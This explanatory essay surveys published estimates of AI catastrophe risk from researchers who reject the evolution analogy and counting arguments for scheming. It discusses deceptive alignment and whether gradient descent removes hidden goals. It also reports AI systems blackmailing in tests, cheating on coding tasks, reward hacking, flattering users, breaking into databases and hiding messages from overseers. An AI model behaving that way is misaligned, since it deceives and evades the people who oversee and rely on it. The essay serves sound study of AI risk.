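# What Risk of AI Catastrophe Remains for Those Who Reject the Evolution Analogy and Counting Arguments

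## The two rejected arguments and why rejecting them leaves some risk

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People half-jokingly call the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe their p(doom). They often mean different things by it, since the event, time limit and conditions vary from person to person.

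Two arguments have done a lot to raise estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. The evolution analogy holds that AI training will miss its target, just as natural selection failed to make humans want reproductive success. The counting argument holds that dangerous goals outnumber safe ones among the goals an AI could have and still do well in training, so training will probably produce a dangerous one. The machine learning researchers Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Alex Turner have each rejected at least one of these arguments in print. None of them says the risk is zero, and Belrose and Pope have published an estimate of about 1%. Residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that an author still accepts after rejecting such an argument.

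An optimist in this debate is someone who has rejected one or both arguments in print and thinks that people can probably keep AI under control, or that the case against this is weak. A pessimist thinks catastrophe from misaligned AI is likely, or at least likely enough (about one in ten or more) to outweigh other concerns.

Both arguments are about training, which works roughly as follows. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) measures the error in each batch of predictions and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people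 rate the model's answers and further training adjusts the model to give the kind they rate highly.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Pessimists worry most about scheming, sometimes called deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own aims. Good behaviour is then poor evidence of good aims, because a schemer would pass the same tests as an honest system.

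### The evolution analogy and Pope's reply

In a loose sense, natural selection trained humans for one result, the spread of their genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Yet humans care about food, sex, status, friends and music, and many use contraception. According to the evolution analogy, if such long and harsh selection for one thing can produce minds that want other things, then training an AI with SGD may do the same.

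Pessimists draw a second lesson from the same history. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards and went far beyond what selection had directly built in. Pessimists expect AI to go through a similar jump, called the "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities suddenly improve across many fields at once and the techniques that had kept it aligned stop working.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump in human capabilities to a peculiarity of evolution. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only the genome is passed on, and it changes very little each generation. Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step evolution takes. Human culture later allowed people to pass on some of what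 they learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth of a generation's learning is passed on this way, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the jump came when culture began to preserve what they learned.

AI developers leave no comparable reserve unused. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and SGD adjusts the model itself directly. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's experience, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose objective doesn't refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers may well have problems with their fuel tanks, but they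 can't learn anything about those problems from EVO-Inc.

He gives a similar answer about human aims. A human brain keeps learning from birth to death, so someone who grows up in a modern city is a new training run on different data, which is why she behaves differently from a hunter-gatherer. The analogy usually treats humans as a single system, "trained" in the ancestral environment and "deployed" in the modern one, where their behaviour no longer promoted genetic fitness. But the hunter-gatherer and the city dweller were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show one trained system going astray when it meets new inputs, as the analogy requires.

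Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thought this standard far too strict. If understanding the mechanism behind a precedent disqualified it wherever that mechanism does not directly apply, we would have to discard most arguments from precedent, and sceptics do not propose that rule for other subjects. A reply beneath his essay, apparently by Pope, repeats the point of the clown example, that two situations can look alike but have causal structures so different that one is no evidence about the other. Pope's rule seems right when the mechanism accounts for the whole outcome, but it is harder to say how often it does. An analogy whose cause is only partly understood can still provide a little evidence.

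Many models are now trained to reason at length in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and one reader asked whether very long chains on hard problems come close to meeting Pope's three conditions. One answer, from the discussion under Pope's essay, is that developers can train a model on its reasoning, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each chain with what it has already learned about human values, while an animal brain starts from scratch. The disanalogy therefore still holds, though it depends on developers continuing to train models on their reasoning.

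Pope rejects the evolution analogy, but he thinks a fast takeoff could still happen for other reasons. AIs might contribute to AI research, or they might seek out new training data that gives them new abilities. He considers the second riskier because it allows strange feedback that could move an AI away from human-compatible values. He calls the risk manageable, but adds that the longer-term effects of training models on the output of earlier models may be less predictable.

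### The counting argument and the overfitting parallel

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest statement of the counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, though he did not find it conclusive. The argument starts from the premise that performing well in training may be a good strategy for gaining power. A model with almost any long-term goal might reason that it should behave now, so that its goal isn't trained away, and act on that goal later. If so, a very wide variety of goals would lead such a model, called a schemer, to score well, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

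Carlsmith relies on a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without an explanation of why training would avoid them, scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human level, coherently goal-directed and aware of its own situation, and that developers have trained by baseline methods on diverse, long, real-world tasks. This is the probability of scheming, not of catastrophe. He also gives several reasons for comfort. Training might keep changing a schemer's goals despite its good behaviour, in which case scheming would fail to preserve them. A schemer must also reason about when to behave and when to defect, which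 may worsen its performance. He even warns that counting can mislead by neglecting how strongly training selects among the candidates.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, pressed that last point much harder with a parody that has the same structure. A network must implement a fairly specific function to generalize, that is, to give right answers on problems outside its training data. A network that overfits, matching the training data but failing elsewhere, can do almost anything on problems it has not seen. By this reasoning, SGD should select an overfitting network because there are "more" of them, yet networks generalize all the time.

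Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add four-digit numbers. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 100 million possible problems, and the sum can take 19,999 values. A function from problems to answers assigns one of those 19,999 values to each problem, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

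Requiring the right answer to each of the 992 training problems leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions, exactly one of which is addition. A function drawn at random from the rest would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting an unseen problem right, so it would typically solve about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million. The share of functions that solve more than half of those problems is so small that Belrose and Pope's high-precision software rounded it to zero. The real network did generalize to problems outside its training set, although counting functions this way would imply that no network could learn addition from 992 examples.

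Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training scores but less than 53% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD found a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close to it in parameter space. Larger networks can represent still more bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

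Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability in the absence of a reason to favour some. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The classic example is Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in passing. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one chooses the chord by picking two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. To know which answer is right, one would have to know how the chord was chosen. Similarly, to assign probabilities to the outcomes of training,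 one would have to know what SGD favours.

They conclude that the spontaneous emergence of scheming deserves a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Carlsmith, Hubinger and Turner on the parallel

Carlsmith welcomed the critique and said that it would be an important update for his own p(doom) if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus. But he did not think the parallel showed that they were. He gave the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should give a substantial probability to Chinese. They then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong prediction about Bob's leisure, but it is not clear that this is much of a reason to doubt the prediction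 about his choice of restaurant.

The discovery that SGD does not overfit may not bear on scheming. It would do so only if it showed that SGD prefers some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asked what that property could be. If SGD prefers models that act consistently during and after training, a schemer in a sense has that property, because it pursues the same goal throughout. If SGD prefers simplicity, a schemer might benefit, since it can make do with a simpler goal. He thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably outweighs this advantage. He also pointed out that Belrose and Pope had left aside two arguments in his report that concern the path training takes and do not reduce to counting.

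Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper that gave the idea of scheming its modern form, objected to the parallel itself. He argued that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs, when a sound argument counts the programs or network parameter settings that implement those functions. One function can have a huge number of implementations.

A one-megabyte computer file, which has about 8 million bits, shows the difference. Suppose that a table that memorizes the training data fills half the file. The other 4 million bits can be anything, so about 2^4,000,000 files contain the table. A short program that computes the right answers might take 8,000 bits. The remaining 7,992,000 bits can hold arbitrary comments that the computer ignores, so about 2^7,992,000 files contain the program. Counted this way, files with the general solution vastly outnumber files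 with the memorized one, so counting predicts that networks generalize. Hubinger said that he had always meant his argument for scheming in some such sense, and that the failure of the overfitting argument therefore does not undermine it.

Turner, who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay and written a similar memo, agreed that counting parameter settings makes much more sense than counting functions, but he did not believe anyone had done it. Doing so would require showing how much of parameter space leads to scheming and how much does not, while accounting for the many equivalent settings. Hubinger had granted that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively. He offered simplified models as substitutes, such as a preference for short programs, but these seemed to Turner even less relevant to neural networks than counting functions. Hubinger answered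 that he had no airtight proof, only a style of reasoning he considered sound, and that people have to work with the most realistic model they can still reason about.

The count over functions fails, and Hubinger rejects it as firmly as its critics do. The count over parameters may be valid in form, but nobody has yet carried it out for schemers and non-schemers, so it does not provide a number. Carlsmith's hazy version still supports the claim that people who know little about what training favours should not be sure that it avoids schemers. This is a reason to distrust a very low estimate of the chance of scheming, but it gives little support for a high one.

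The evidence about generalization is also limited. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video-game level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although astronomically many wrong rules would still have fitted the data. This is encouraging about ordinary mistakes in learning, but another reader replied that an agent that simple has no conception of its own training and could not scheme. A capable schemer would fetch the coin wherever it lay, so moving the coin would not distinguish it from an honest agent.

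### What withdrawing an argument does to a probability

Refuting an argument for catastrophe removes a reason to believe the conclusion, but showing that the conclusion is false would take a different kind of evidence. Similarly, if a jury learns that a prosecution witness lied, it should set her testimony aside and return to what it would have thought without her, rather than conclude that the defendant is innocent.

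Suppose a woman puts her p(doom) at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, partly because the counting argument led her to multiply her odds by five. Before that, her odds were 1 to 20. She then reads Belrose and Pope, who persuade her to drop the argument entirely. Her odds return to 1 to 20, which is a probability of 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Her estimate has fallen by about three quarters but is still well above zero.

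How far a reader's estimate of the risk falls when she rejects an argument depends on how much the argument had raised it. If her estimate was 20% and the argument had doubled her odds, rejecting it lowers the estimate to 11%. The estimate would fall to 1% only if the argument had multiplied her odds by about 25. People seldom record these factors, which may be one reason why two readers can accept the same refutation and end up with very different estimates.

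The counting argument also bears only on catastrophes that begin with misaligned AI. Suppose that 15 of her 20 percentage points came from scheming and the other 5 from people using obedient AI to do terrible things. Dividing the odds of the scheming part by five lowers it from 15% to 3.4%. The other 5% doesn't change, so her total falls to 8.4%.

The same arithmetic applies to the 0.1% that Belrose and Pope give for scheming. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% means dividing the odds by more than 300, though the comparison is rough because the two figures assume somewhat different conditions. Withdrawing one argument could do that only if nearly the whole case had depended on it. Belrose and Pope do claim that almost all arguments for scheming depend on indifference reasoning, but they also offer some positive evidence about what SGD favours. They write that deep networks behave like collections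 of shallower ones, and that shallow networks would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. They add that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle cue that it could now escape. The essay covers these points in a few lines and promises a fuller treatment later. The 0.1% figure is justified only if they hold for future systems as well, which is much harder to establish than the failure of the counting argument. Carlsmith said that he would happily give counting arguments less attention if this kind of evidence were solid.

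Turner argues in his memo that certain arguments for doom are invalid, and says he became more optimistic once he stopped relying on them, but he states that he is not making a positive argument that alignment is easy. He also limits his claims to models that come out of pretraining and light RLHF, excluding systems that developers purposely train to be agentic and autonomous. Even for the models he covers, he wants developers to keep testing for scheming. He worries about people turning AIs into agents and setting them to work on large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and the centralization of power and wealth in opaque automated systems and their owners.

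## The published estimates and what each one counts

Of the optimists covered here, only Belrose and Pope have estimated the probability of catastrophe itself. Their essay *AI is easy to control*, published in late 2023 at the launch of their website, AI Optimists, put the risk at 1%. They called it "a tail risk worth considering" but denied that it was the dominant risk in the world. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic than they are, took the 1% to be the risk of human extinction from future AI.

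In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose explained that her and Pope's 1% estimate left out misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with an AI that does what they ask. They therefore didn't mean it as a total for AI risk. She gave no figure for misuse. When another commenter called the overall outcome roughly a 50/50 bet, she replied that human history suggests the probability of doom through unilateral action is far below 50%, which could mean 20% or 0.01%.

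It was also unclear at first which AIs the 1% covered. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, commented on Byrnes's post that he too was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people. He worried about far smarter systems deployed where nobody can easily monitor them, and he could not tell whether Belrose and Pope had those in mind. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that they did make a claim about superhuman AI, based on the idea that each controllable generation can help control the next. Belrose denied that her arguments need AI to resemble a language model. She thought they would hold as long as developers use "white-box" optimization, which means adjusting the network's parameters directly, as SGD does. The 1% therefore applies to a broad range of AIs but counts only a narrow range of causes of catastrophe.

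In 2024, Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming at 0.1%. The chance of a catastrophe caused by scheming would be lower, since a schemer might fail or get caught. If they held both estimates at the same time, scheming could account for at most a tenth of their 1%. Because the 1% also excludes misuse, most of it would have to come from AI that goes wrong in some other way, perhaps because developers deliberately trained it to pursue goals. This is only a rough inference from two essays written some months apart.

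Both estimates are more than two and a half years old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since, so the figures may not reflect what Belrose or Pope thinks in October 2026.

### Turner's four worries

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) gives no numerical estimate for any of his four worries: agents set to work on large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and centralized power and wealth.

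In each of these, people either build the agent and give it the project or hand over the decision because a competitor has already done so, so the model doesn't need to develop a secret plan during training. Turner also cites the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who expects an AI to try to take over the world because somebody will deliberately create one to do so. She points out that this doesn't assume the AI is malicious.

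The list overlaps very little with what Belrose and Pope estimated. Belrose says their 1% excludes misuse by states. Extinction is also a poor measure of the two economic worries, because people could permanently lose their influence over society and still survive.

A critic in the discussion beneath the memo agreed with Turner that pretraining and light RLHF probably won't produce a schemer, but put the chance of one closer to 5% than 0.1% and called existential risk from misalignment substantial. Someone replied that "our chances look not-great overall", but that most of their own probability of doom came from things that don't look like language models scheming. The reply is apparently Turner's, since it answers the critic's objections to his claim one by one. If so, he had rejected the counting argument completely and was still fairly gloomy about the overall risk. Even if someone else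 wrote it, Turner had still named four routes that his case against the counting argument does not address.

### What Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject and concede

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences. They predict that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject both the argument and the way Yudkowsky and Soares defend it. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an obvious stake in the question. They open by noting that critics of their work expect it to destroy the world.

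They reject the evolution analogy on much the same grounds as Pope. They argue that natural selection resembles training an algorithm that then trains a neural network, so it would be unsurprising if the network were hard to predict from the outer process's objective. Because SGD modifies the network directly, they think learning within a human lifetime is the better comparison. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

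Barnett and colleagues also reject a relative of the counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that many different goals could lead an AI to behave nicely in some situations, and that most of these goals turn out badly when the AI pursues them hard. The reply uses the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most of the possible goals are not generous. But Barnett and colleagues consider a plot implausible without specific evidence for it. The example relies heavily on what everybody already knows about coworkers, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could seize power and get away with it.

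The book's online appendix lists real cases of AI models behaving badly, such as blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks, praising Hitler and driving users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognizably human and rare, so it is better evidence of "human drives" than of alien ones. A reader of their essay rightly objected that this is not much comfort, because a person who became superintelligent might be a disaster too. Showing that an AI's motives resemble ours weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but it lowers the risk only if motives like ours are safe in something that powerful.

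Barnett and colleagues concede some risk. They think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy, where a model flatters its user, and reward hacking, where it gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. They call such behaviour "certainly concerning". They also expect AIs to pass through a stage in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances. They compare AIs at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect developers to notice and correct problems during this stage, as engineers did with cars and planes, and as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, believe that developers get only one try.

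So the three expect AIs that sometimes resist control, and they are relying on the faults to show up while people can still fix them. They don't estimate how likely this is to go wrong. Their essay argues against the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and a person could agree with all of it and still have a p(doom) of 1% or 10%.

### Low estimates that moved

Four other people have published revisions of their low estimates. Their reasons for those estimates differed from the optimists', so they appear here only for comparison.

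One member of the optimists' Discord server argued that AIs of roughly human ability could do an enormous amount of safety research within a few months. Their risk estimate had fallen from about 10% to under 5%, and they already said that most of the remaining uncertainty was about governance and misuse. A year or so later, they put the risk nearer 20%. The increase came mostly from counting more kinds of catastrophe. They explained that the earlier number had probably covered only extinction, while the later one included outcomes such as stable totalitarianism, meaning a tyranny that can never be overthrown. They had become slightly more hopeful about the technical side and less certain about governance, and thought their median had hardly changed.

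The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, also came to consider more kinds of risk. In December 2025 he put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and he later said that he would have given perhaps 1% for the collapse of civilization. A few months after the December estimate, he gave about 10% for extinction or collapse in an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. He still thought a superintelligence would have very little reason to kill us, but he had previously considered only that risk. Once he saw how faithfully AI agents carry out instructions, he began to worry about people who might tell one to design a deadly virus.

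Smith's 10% is a rough estimate. He based it partly on the answers of several AI models, which started at about 1.5% and rose to 10%, but no higher, as he "badgered" them. He then found a cluster of forecasters around the same figure in a 2023 study. He expected some people to survive the catastrophe he had in mind, and did not know whether they could rebuild, so his estimate for an existential catastrophe is somewhere below 10%. Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse with no recovery, but Smith declined to give a number.

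The blogger Liam Robins published his calculations in both years, so readers can see what changed. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), he started from 11 claims, each of which would undercut the case for doom if true. He gave most of them a probability and arrived at a 30.63% probability of doom. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials behaved as if things would be fine. The result was a 2.76% probability of doom by 2040.

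Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, puts the starting figure at 42.22%. He gives the previous year's numbers as 37.5% and 3.38%, slightly higher than in the original post. They differ only because he gave the claim that AI won't try to conquer the universe 50% in the original post and 25% in the later account.

Some of the change between the two years reflects new evidence. He cut his estimate of the chance that human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 from 15% to 5%. He also cut the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, after AI systems had broken into databases and hidden messages from their overseers. But he raised from 20% to 30% the chance that people would identify a misaligned AI and stop it. Incidents such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face had alarmed the laboratories and the government, which he took as a sign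 that trouble will come gradually enough for people to respond. Smith likewise said that agents going off track made him less worried, because society tends to ignore a danger until a small version of it happens.

Most of the rise has nothing to do with any of this. Robins decided that he had been wrong to discount so heavily. He dropped the adjustments for failed prophecies and for the confidence of developers and officials, and he replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average, 60% on their figure of 0.88% and 40% on his own:

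0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If he had applied the old discounts to the new starting figure, he would have got 3.8%. New evidence therefore accounts for less than half a percentage point of the rise from 3.38%, and the change of method accounts for almost 14 points. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. His headline number depends mainly on how much he trusts other people's judgment over his own.

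Robins's figure also mixes different catastrophes. The probabilities he lists reproduce his 42.22%. The chance that superintelligence arrives is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Multiplying that by 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8, for the chance that it is also dangerous, unaligned and bent on conquest, gives 47.5%. Multiplying again by the chances that people fail to stop it (0.7) and that it doesn't spare them (0.99) gives 32.9%. That leaves a 46.6% chance that superintelligence arrives but is aligned or otherwise no threat. He gives peace only an 80% chance in those cases, and the other 20% adds 9.3 percentage points. More than a fifth of his starting figure thus comes from futures in which AI never turns against people. In 2025 he mentioned permanent dictatorship and war between rival AIs as things that might go wrong in such futures.

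Nathan Young instead lowered his estimate from about 5% to about 1%, in a forum post he wrote in half an hour. He thought that forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI were moving later, which would give governments more time to regulate. He also thought that AI revenue seemed to be spreading across many companies, which would make it easier for governments to restrain any one of them, and that the public was coming to dislike AI. He weighed these points against the rivalry between the United States and China and the possibility that humanity gets only one attempt. It is hard to see how these considerations add up to a fivefold fall, as one reader pointed out. The point about forecasts also looks weaker now if Robins is right about the past year's progress.

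### The figures side by side

Young, Smith, Robins and the member of the Discord server are in the table for comparison only.

| Who | Date | Estimate | Event | Time limit | Left out or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | 2023 | 1% | Human extinction from AI, according to Byrnes | None in his summary | Misuse |
| Belrose and Pope | 2024 | 0.1% or less | Training spontaneously produces a schemer | None given | Whether the schemer succeeds; all other routes |
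| Turner | 2024 | No number | Existential catastrophe by any of four routes | None given | How likely each route is |
| Barnett and colleagues | 2025 | No number | They reject near-certain extinction | None given | How likely a lesser or less certain catastrophe is |
| Discord member (comparison) | About 2023 | Under 5% | Probably extinction alone | None given | Lasting tyranny |
| Discord member (comparison) | A year or so later | Nearer 20% | Extinction, stable totalitarianism, suffering on a vast scale | None given | How the total divides |
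| Young (comparison) | About 2025 | 1%, down from 5% | "Doom", undefined | None given | What counts as doom |
| Smith (comparison), cited by Shapira | December 2025 | 0.1%; perhaps 1% | Extinction; collapse of civilization | None given | People misusing AI agents |
| Smith (comparison), interviewed by Shapira | Early 2026 | About 10% | Extinction or collapse of civilization | Roughly the next 20 years | Whether survivors could rebuild |
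| Robins (comparison) | June 2025 | 2.76% | "Doom", including some futures with aligned AI | 2040 | Benevolent rule by AI |
| Robins (comparison) | August 2026 | 17.42% | His own "doom" averaged with the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | How the total divides |

The choice of which event to count can affect an estimate more than any disagreement about AI. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, commenting on Robins's 2025 post, gave his own p(doom) as 20–30% and his probability of literal extinction as under 5%. Most of his p(doom) comes from futures in which people lose power over what happens to them but stay alive and may even have nice lives. Robins had written that he would be content with such a future. He is a utilitarian who cares only about how much pleasure and pain there is, so he doesn't mind if an AI is in charge as long as it treats everyone well. Wildeford could therefore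 count a future as doom that Robins would not, even if they agreed on every detail of what will happen.

Even a carefully defined estimate can leave out some catastrophes. In the 2023 study on which Robins first relied, a group of forecasters sceptical of AI risk gave an average of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that an AI could seize total power and still keep more than a million people alive. He thinks this is more likely than extinction if misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and the study's definition would probably miss it. The organizers had also sought out sceptics for the group, so the 0.12% is a poor guide to what most superforecasters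 believe.

Time limits make a similar difference. In a 2026 survey that Robins cites, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The 2100 figure is 24 times the 2030 figure. An estimate of 1% with no date could be higher or lower than these forecasts, depending on the period it covers.

### Adding up the routes

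Suppose a woman accepts 1% as the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. She also gives 3% to misuse, 3% to a small group gaining lasting control over society, and 4% to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions hand work and decisions to AI. All four numbers are made up. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding every one of them is

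0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.894

and her total is 10.6%. She can say 1% when somebody asks about misaligned AI and 10.6% when somebody asks about AI, without contradicting herself. If a breakthrough in alignment took her 1% to zero and changed nothing else, the total would still be 9.7%.

The routes are probably not independent, and her four estimates only narrow the total to between 4% and 11%. If no two routes could happen together, the total would be 11%, the sum of her estimates. If they all tended to happen in the same futures, such as those in which AI improves too fast for anyone to respond, it could be as low as 4%, the largest of the four.

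Belrose weakly expects defence to have the advantage over attack in a world with powerful AI, which would help limit misuse, but she expects this mainly because power will become more centralized. Anyone who lowers her 3% estimate for misuse for this reason should also reconsider her 3% estimate for concentration of power, since centralization could increase that risk.

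## Why the control optimists say 1% and not zero

In *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope compare the ways developers can control an AI with the ways people control one another. Parents and schools can only influence a child from the outside, through example, reward and punishment. These methods are crude, yet most people grow up reasonably well disposed towards others. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Belrose and Pope argue that anyone who could observe and change everything in a human brain could calculate which connections to alter to get the behaviour they wanted. Developers can do this with a neural network, though nobody can with a brain, because they can read and change all the network's weights.

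Developers also choose all the data a model learns from. They can restore the model to an earlier state and repeat an experiment on identical copies, changing one thing at a time, whereas a human subject remembers the last experiment. Belrose and Pope therefore expect methods of controlling AIs to improve faster than methods of controlling people.

Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, disputes most of Belrose and Pope's essay. In the part he quotes on human values, they argue that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful. They think values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them, and children learn them within a few years. They add that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this looks as if it could continue indefinitely.

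Most of these steps compare AIs with people or describe existing models, which isn't enough to support a figure as low as 1%. Belrose and Pope admit that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. An AI that is much easier to control than a person could still be dangerous if it were far more powerful. The low figure depends mainly on the generational step, because only that step extends the argument from today's models to systems that could overpower humanity.

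That step has to be very reliable. Suppose there are ten handovers from one generation to the next, and each has an independent 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. These numbers are made up, but they give a total risk of

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

To keep the total at 1%, the risk at each handover would have to be about 0.1%.

The remaining 1% could come from a failure at any of these steps. Training might leave a dangerous aim in place, or teach a model to earn high ratings without instilling the raters' values. A system might change after its developers finish testing it, or one generation of AI systems might fail to control the next.

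It is less clear whether the 1% covers carelessness. Byrnes would expect a catastrophic takeover even if somebody found an easy way to control AI, because not everyone would use it. Some people would give an AI a strong drive toward a result they want themselves. Others would think it unethical to make only subservient AIs, or would trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Belrose replied that this was outside the scope of her response, since the 1% excludes misuse-type failures. But many of the people Byrnes has in mind don't want to hurt anyone. If somebody ignores good practice and an AI escapes and kills everyone, Byrnes would call that a catastrophic accident. If Belrose counts such accidents as misuse, the 1% covers only AIs that go wrong even though their developers used the available methods properly.

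### What access to the weights allows

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He saw the weights as a reason for hope, but thought that slow progress in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, undermined that hope. He also expected that researchers who understood networks would learn how to make them more capable before learning how to align them. Everyone would then have to hold back from using the capability discovery until someone worked out alignment.

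Byrnes illustrates the gap with a language model that reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt. He might need decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that reliably pitches to the left in thin air can probably find out why fairly quickly. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, was more hopeful. He thought researchers could have a rigorous theory and tools for such questions in less than a decade, as long as developers didn't keep switching to networks that work in entirely different ways.

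Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the claim. He and Belrose used "white box" to mean only that developers can optimize the weights directly. A developer can therefore train away an answer she dislikes without knowing what any of the weights does.

Pope is right that Soares's objection misses this. But a developer can only train away a fault that affects something she measures. To remove a bad aim on purpose, she has to detect it in the model's behaviour or by examining the network's internals. If the model behaves well whenever she tests it, she has to rely on examining the internals. Pessimists fear this case most, and it is also where Soares's doubts about interpretability matter most.

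Belrose and Pope think training would often remove a bad aim without anyone detecting it. They argue that if an AI is secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent (the general method of which SGD is a version) will tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and use it for something that improves performance. In its simplest form, gradient descent changes each weight *w* by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

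Here *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training data, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A secret plan affects the update only through its effect on the loss. Circuitry that only stores the plan takes up capacity the network could use to reduce errors, so training has some tendency to reuse it. Sam Marks, who disagrees with much of the essay, accepts that gradient descent probably makes it harder for a network to keep thoughts that don't help it score well.

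Samin points out that a schemer's bad goal does help its performance, because the goal is why it tries to perform well. Training will make such an agent better at scoring, but may not push it to change its goal. The argument from gradient descent therefore works against a plot that doesn't improve performance, but is much weaker against a goal that motivates good performance. The dispute over counting arguments did not settle how often training produces such a goal.

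Soares also accused Belrose and Pope of confusing an AI that knows what people want with one that cares. Everybody agrees that a capable AI will know what people want. Pope answered that their point was about the order in which a network learns things. He argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to the network's decisions, so developers will get an aligned AI before one capable of destroying civilization. A reader objected that the essay's examples were about judging actions morally, which an AI could do without caring.

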